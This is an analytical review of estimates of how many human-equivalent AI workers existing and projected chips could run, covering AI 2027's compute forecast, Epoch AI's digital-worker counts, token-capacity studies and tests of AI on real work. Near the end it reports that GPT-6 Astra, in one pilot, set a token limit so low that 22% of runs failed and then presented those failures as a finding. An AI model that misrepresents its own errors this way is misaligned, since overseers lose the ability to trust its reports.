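The chip method is closest to the worker formula. It takes Todd's estimate for GPT-4 on an H100 as 256 tokens a second, divides by 100 for a model with 100 times the parameters, and multiplies by 102 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's projection for one frontier company. If utilisation rose from Todd's 15% to 50%, the range of worker counts would become 65 to 750 million.

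The fifth method adjusts the others for the number of tokens an AI needs to match human work. At reading speed, about 5.3 tokens a second, the chip method gives 49.5 million workers. If an AI needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, the estimate falls to 49,500. The participants considered multipliers from 10 to 100,000 without evidence for any particular one, so the choice of multiplier alone can change the estimate by a factor of 10,000. They concluded that the first human-level AIs would probably number between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. The average of their results across methods and years was 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. These averages mean little because they depend on how many years and methods one includes.

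A commenter objected to counting only one developer's chips, arguing that a company whose AI could do any remote job would profit from every chip it rented. It could therefore outbid other customers for cloud computing and use the profits to rent more. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whoever won. The chips would also run human-level AI if someone leaked the model online. The commenter accepted that a government or a cautious company might keep the model on its own chips for security, but expected that to last only a few months.

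This objection is persuasive for any period longer than the first months, but its effect on the count is limited. If the leading company already has 15% to 20% of the world's AI chips, as the AI 2027 forecast assumes, using all the world's chips would raise the count by only a factor of five to seven.

### AI 2027's million fast copies

AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), gives the most detailed derivation of the group. Dean expected the world's AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That is growth of 2.25 times a year, because each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He expected the leading company to have about 15 million H100-equivalents on average in the last quarter of 2027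 and to use 6% of them, roughly a million, to run AI researchers.

Because decoding depends on memory bandwidth, Dean converted this budget into 10,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with 200 times the bandwidth of an H100. To show the trade-off between the speed and number of AI researchers, he considered 1,000 of these chips, each running its own copy of a model with 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fills 5 of each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes remain for the key-value cache, which he calculated was enough for 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens each. At one conversation per researcher, the 1,000 chips could run 440,000 AI researchers. Each decoding step reads the 16 terabytes of parameters and cache, so a chip that moves 720 terabytes a second generates 45 tokens a second for each researcher.

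At the other extreme, ten chips share one copy of the model and serve only ten conversations. The 1,000 chips then run 1,000 researchers at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each researcher is 30 times as fast, but total output falls by over 90%, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean's figure of 440 conversations also depends on model design. With the dimensions he gave, ordinary attention would need about 250 gigabytes of cache per conversation, so only 44 would fit. His figure implies a design that shrinks the cache tenfold, which is plausible.

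Dean expected better algorithms to shrink the best model to 2 trillion parameters by late 2027. His headline result is about 1 million copies, each running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. That works out to the output of 50 million people at 10 words a second each, or 400 million at Aschenbrenner's rate. Dean's table has lower figures for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. They would match about 19 million people at 10 words a second.

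Dean called his forecasts of chip production and ownership informed but uncertain, and his division of the company's chips between uses a best guess. He expected the leading company's computing to cost $40 billion in 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent at close to that annual rate in the third quarter. This supports his spending forecast, but the number of copies also depends on chips that did not exist when he wrote and on how far models can shrink.

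### Increasing returns

All of these counts describe a workforce at one moment. In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (March 2025), Erdil and Besiroglu considered how output grows as the number of chips grows. A company can train a model once and then run many copies of it, so extra chips can be used both to run more copies and to train a better model for all the copies to use.

Let f(T, I) be the output from T units of compute for training and I for inference. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that doubling I doubles output, because it doubles the number of copies. They also assumed that a developer can divide T by any factor x and keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c, where c measures how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which is proportional to I × T^c by the first assumption.

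Doubling the chips doubles both T and I, so output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c). The authors took c to be around 1, which makes the factor about four. Among the techniques in Epoch AI's earlier survey, training a small model on more data implies a c of about 0.6 and a factor of about three, while drawing many answers and keeping the best implies a c of 2 and a factor of eight.

Training compute can be traded for inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude, but the argument holds as long as the ratio between the two stays within that range. The tradeoff must eventually fail, because otherwise, with enough chips, generating a token would take less than one FLOP. The argument also leaves out falling prices, which would reduce the value of the extra output.

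They illustrated the effect with an economy in which AIs make only chips. Of K chips, a fraction q trains models and the rest make more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

With c = 1, q = ½ and both quantities starting at 1, the equations have an exact solution in which K = (T² + 1)/2 and T = tan(t/4 + π/4). Both become infinite at t = π, whereas under exponential growth they would always stay finite. The article's informal explanation, that T doubles whenever K doubles, overstates the acceleration. Once both are large, each doubling of K raises T and the growth rate of K by about 41%. The model omits wear on chips, limits on materials and tasks that AI cannot do, so real growth would stop well short of infinity. The model still shows why a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by a fixed number of workers per chip may underestimate growth.

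Later that month, Erdil and eight co-authors published the documentation for GATE, a model of how AI automates the economy. Epoch AI's list of work by its director, Jaime Sevilla, describes GATE as an "integrated assessment model", which links a technical process to its economic effects.

### Researchers and experiments compete for chips

More AI workers may not produce proportionally more research. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires the same kind of chips that run the AI workers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes this as a major obstacle to rapid takeoff, since a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel.

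The same concern explains why Dean kept AI researchers at 6% of the company's chips throughout 2027. He expected that a larger share would supply plenty of research labour but leave too little computing for experiments. He gave experiments 35% of the chips by the end of the year, so moving another 6% from them would double the number of AI researchers and cut experiments by only a sixth. Dean must have thought extra researchers would add very little by then, because otherwise that trade would be worth making. Aschenbrenner split the chips evenly between experiments and AI researchers, giving researchers a far larger share relative to experiments than Dean did.

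In Dean's figures, the compute available for experiments would also fall relative to the number of workers. For 2024, he assumed that OpenAI had about 1,000 employees and used about 10,000 H100s for experiments, or ten per employee. In late 2027, 5.25 million H100-equivalents would serve AI researchers doing the work of about 19 million people, or roughly 0.3 per human equivalent.

Aschenbrenner called compute for experiments probably the most important bottleneck. He did not expect a million times more research effort to make progress a million times faster, but he thought AI researchers could use each chip at least ten times as well. They could check code for bugs before running it, choose only the most informative experiments and learn to predict large results from small ones. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding mistakes and uninformative experiments would cut the compute needed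 for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Small experiments can also produce important results. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only eight chips and a few days to train.

Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised a good objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people at the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier, which suggests that researchers without chips achieve little. Aschenbrenner replied that far fewer academics are comparable to lab staff, that most had worked on other subjects, and that they lack the labs' unpublished knowledge. These points weaken Bradbury's comparison. Aschenbrenner added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have much more experiment compute than OpenAI without making much faster progress, but a rumour about two companies is poor evidence on how much chips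 matter.

Aschenbrenner also argued that progress could sustain itself. Algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years, while research staff at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold, so efficiency seemed to grow more than in proportion to research effort. But the labs' computing power also grew over those years, and he attributed all of the progress to researchers. Forethought also found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. It expected limits on experiments and months-long training runs to slow any acceleration, but still thought acceleration was plausible even with a fixed stock of chips.

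## Epoch's count of digital workers and its 2026 measures of capacity

The takeoff forecasts count workers running on future chips. In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI instead estimated how many people's work OpenAI could do with the chips it already used for inference, on tasks that GPT-5, its leading model at the time, could perform. Their median was 7 million "digital workers", Epoch AI's term for AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

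### From chips to tokens to workers

Using reports in the technology news outlet The Information, they put OpenAI's total computing at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. About 44% of this, or 480,000, ran models for users. They assumed 4-bit numbers on chips that support them, 8-bit on the rest, and utilisation between 5% and 30%. This gave about 10^25 FLOP a day. At full speed with 8-bit numbers, 480,000 H100s would do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so the estimate implies utilisation of around 12%, a little below Todd's 15%.

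The chip count is consistent with later data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI at 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If these are year-end figures, growth at a constant percentage rate gives about 1.2 million in early October 2025.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size. Epoch guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies a capacity of 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this range against usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and Epoch projected about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added a quarter for API customers, bringing the total to 20 trillion.

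They combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The close agreement between the approaches is weaker support than it appears, because the first estimates how many tokens the chips could produce and the second estimates how many people requested. The second also depends directly on the figure of 4,000 tokens per message, for which they gave no source in the text. They saw some support in Google's reported 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 32 trillion a day, but Epoch AI later judged that Google's totals very likely include input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google's models would have generated under 4 trillion output tokens a day.

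Epoch used two measures of a day's work to convert tokens into workers. The first is the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. That is 8.4 tokens a second, close to Davidson's figure of 10. The second comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and is based on software tasks it had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour.

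| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per eight-hour day | AI workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The METR measure is better evidence because it counts the tokens a model used to finish a job. It implies that GPT-5 needed roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinks in the same working time. Those multipliers are near or below the bottom of the range the BlueDot participants tried. The authors kept both measures because the ratio varies by task. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think.

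It isn't obvious how the two measures combine to give 7 million. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the METR range is 7.6 million, and the midpoint between that and 80 million is about 25 million. The published median is therefore close to what the METR measure gives on its own. The code behind the estimate combines whole probability distributions, which may explain the difference, but the post's one-line summary still refers to tens of millions of workers. As of January 2026, the post carried no correction.

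### The comparison with the brain

The authors also compared their result with the brain-based method. If a person's brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP would match about 116,000 people. They round this to 100,000 and call it around 500 times smaller than the token-based estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, so both the ratio and the summary may be left over from an earlier draft with a higher median.

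The two methods also use different working hours, 24 a day in the brain calculation and eight in the token calculation. With eight hours in both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap between the two estimates shrinks to a factor of 20. Erdil's range for the brain, 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, would give 35,000 to 3.5 million workers, and even the highest figure is only half of Epoch AI's median.

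Some of the remaining gap is probably real. By the authors' figures, GPT-5 used between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP for an hour of METR's software work. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, which is 6 to 360 times as much. Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox predicts a gap like this for programming, but not for physical work such as plumbing. The GATE model accounts for this by letting the computing needed for a worker vary with the task.

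### Half an hour of H100 time

A simpler estimate uses prices instead of token counts. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed also started from METR's tasks and calculated that $80 of model use at retail prices did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so an hour of expert work took half an hour of H100 time. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s. If all of them ran inference, they could do 8 million hours of work every hour.

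Epoch AI's median works out to about 0.2 H100-hours for each hour of work, within a factor of three of the blogger's 0.5. Seven million people working eight hours a day do 56 million hours of work, and 480,000 H100-equivalents supply 11.5 million chip-hours a day. Both estimates use the METR data, so they aren't fully independent.

The 0.5 figure is sensitive to the rental price. Erdil used $2 to $3 an hour for later comparisons. At that price, $6 buys two to three hours of H100 time, which would cut the count from 8 million to between 1.3 and 2 million. Accounting for profit margins would raise the count, because part of the $6 goes to profit rather than computing.

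The blogger concluded that the world had enough chips to replace only about 1% of its billion knowledge workers, even if AI could do everything they do. That figure counts each AI worker as one person, although the AI runs continuously and people work about 40 hours a week. Eight million AI workers running continuously would supply as many hours as 34 million full-time employees, so about 3% is a fairer estimate. The corrected figure still supports the conclusion that chips were scarce in 2025.

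*Compute as People* also cites an experiment on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in each eight-hour run. That is nearly 60 input tokens for every output token, so counting only output tokens can miss much of the compute an AI worker uses.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

The May 2026 study *Is a compute crunch coming?* considered input and output together and covered far more chips than OpenAI's. Epoch AI assumed that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 was serving Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million newer GB300s made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch also required that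 users receive at least 35 tokens a second.

The calculation treats a rack of 72 GB200s as one machine serving a batch of users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, two-thirds of it for processing the prompt. Reading the parameters from memory takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, because the rack must read them once for each of the 1,000 output tokens. Memory traffic for the key-value cache adds half a millisecond per user.

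Operators can do both at once. While memory traffic holds up the writing of replies, idle arithmetic units start on the next users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a batch is then the larger of the two totals:

time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, a larger batch doesn't increase the rack's output, which stays at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. Longer prompts lower the limit, because the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the context length. With 25,000 input tokens, the limit is 130 users.

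A theoretical model like this ignores software delays and traffic between chips. Epoch AI corrected for them using 111 SemiAnalysis test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with an extra 5 milliseconds per token. In a fuller version of the calculation, the correction lowered a rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. None of the fastest test runs used a whole 72-chip rack, so the result is still an extrapolation.

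The table below gives the totals for all the chips. The last column, which is not Epoch AI's, applies the METR measure from the October 2025 post (0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day of work), on the assumption that Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | AI workers on eight-hour days |
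|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 220 million–2.2 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 5–54 million |

These counts assume that all chips run inference, with none used for training or experiments, and that there is enough suitable work for the AI workers. Even under these assumptions, context length alone changes the estimated number of workers by a factor of 40, which is more than most disagreements about the number of chips would change it. Epoch AI took 25,000 input tokens as typical of coding agents, but sessions can run to several hundred thousand.

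The last row is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that chips read the whole prompt anew for each request. An agent usually sends back the same conversation with a little added, so the operator can keep the cache and read only the new part. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of coding agents, reported that chips could reuse stored results for over 95% of the input. They also found that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic that operators serve. Even with reuse, chips must still read the cache for each new output token.

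### Demand and agent capacity

It is harder to say whether there would be enough work for the chips. Epoch AI's proxies for demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, based on applying two rates of use to the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily. The lower rate came from Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day if they sent 25 input tokens for each output token. The higher rate came from Apple, which reportedly allowed some engineers $300 of tokens a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

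At GPT-5's rate on METR tasks, Meta's million tokens would equal one to ten hours of human work per employee per day. That seems high for a company-wide average, since many employees don't write software. Perhaps many of the tokens go to failed attempts or to work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Token use at Google and across all providers had grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI expected token supply, for a fixed model and context length, to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with FLOP/s, and concluded that a shortage was likely near. But the demand figures mix large and small models, and a company that switches to a smaller model can use ten times the tokens without needing ten times the chips. The growth rates therefore suggest a chip shortage but don't establish how severe it is.

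Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index and found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit FLOP/s had grown 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per FLOP/s had therefore risen about 1.8-fold on average.

The index exists because FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to inference performance, as Todd's figures for the H100 and H200 illustrate. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their arithmetic speed.

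This finding seems to conflict with the May study, which projected that capacity would grow at the same rate as FLOP/s for both short and long contexts. The May figure is a long-run projection to 2032 for Nvidia chips running a fixed model, while the November figure covers a single year. Replacing eight-chip servers with racks of 72 linked chips may have given capacity a one-time boost that year. If so, growth in agent capacity should slow towards that of FLOP/s once most chips are in such racks.

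### Why 7 million does not grow with the chips

Multiplying 7 million by 4.6 to get 32 million AI workers would be unreliable. One problem is that the 4.6 is for the world's chips, while the 7 million is for OpenAI's. This mismatch makes little difference, because OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Changes in the models make more difference. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost $30, according to Epoch AI's May study. If price is proportional to the computing used for each token, the same chips produce a third as many tokens with GPT-5.5, and the estimate falls from 32 million to about 11 million. Price also includes profit, so the actual drop may be smaller.

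The number of tokens per task also changes. A model that reasons for longer or checks its work needs more tokens for the same hour of human labour, while a better model may need fewer. The METR range for GPT-5 alone spans a factor of ten, and it doesn't cover later models.

If quality stays fixed, the count grows by much more than 4.6 times. caseymilkweed noted that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years, and projected from a tenfold annual fall that enough chips for 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 would be enough for all of them in 2027. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But most of that gain comes from smaller models catching up with older ones, so a company that wants the best current model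 doesn't benefit from it. A forecaster therefore has to decide which quality of worker to count before choosing a growth rate.

For Epoch AI's next count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which avoided the need to estimate tokens per task. They estimated how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, from 2025 through 2027, and multiplied by the number of sessions each could run. The chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Running nights and weekends, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion employees.

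Li and Bye acknowledged that an agent-hour differs from an hour of human work. An agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something a person would reject. Their range therefore can't be compared with the 7 million to show growth. They also doubted that customers would want so many agents. If a fifth of the computing earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year.

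### The tasks AI can do

These conversions apply only to tasks that AI can already do. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI could do. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that the organisation could hand the task over to AI.

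Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which METR's tasks also involve.

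The result was the same for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the employee standard. A few tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but freelance work shows a similar gap. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 15.8% of paid projects at a quality a client would accept, up from 2.5% when the benchmark began.

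The worker formula doesn't account for failed attempts or the time people spend checking AI work. An operator who runs every freelance project and keeps only the acceptable results uses about six projects' worth of tokens for each one delivered, and someone has to determine which results are acceptable. If checking and repairing a day of AI work took a person one hour, 7 million AI workers would require nearly 900,000 people to do this, far more than the roughly 10,000 that Epoch AI estimated work at all the frontier AI companies.

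These costs drop sharply once a model does a task reliably. Fable 5.1 now usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI partly automates it in its daily work.
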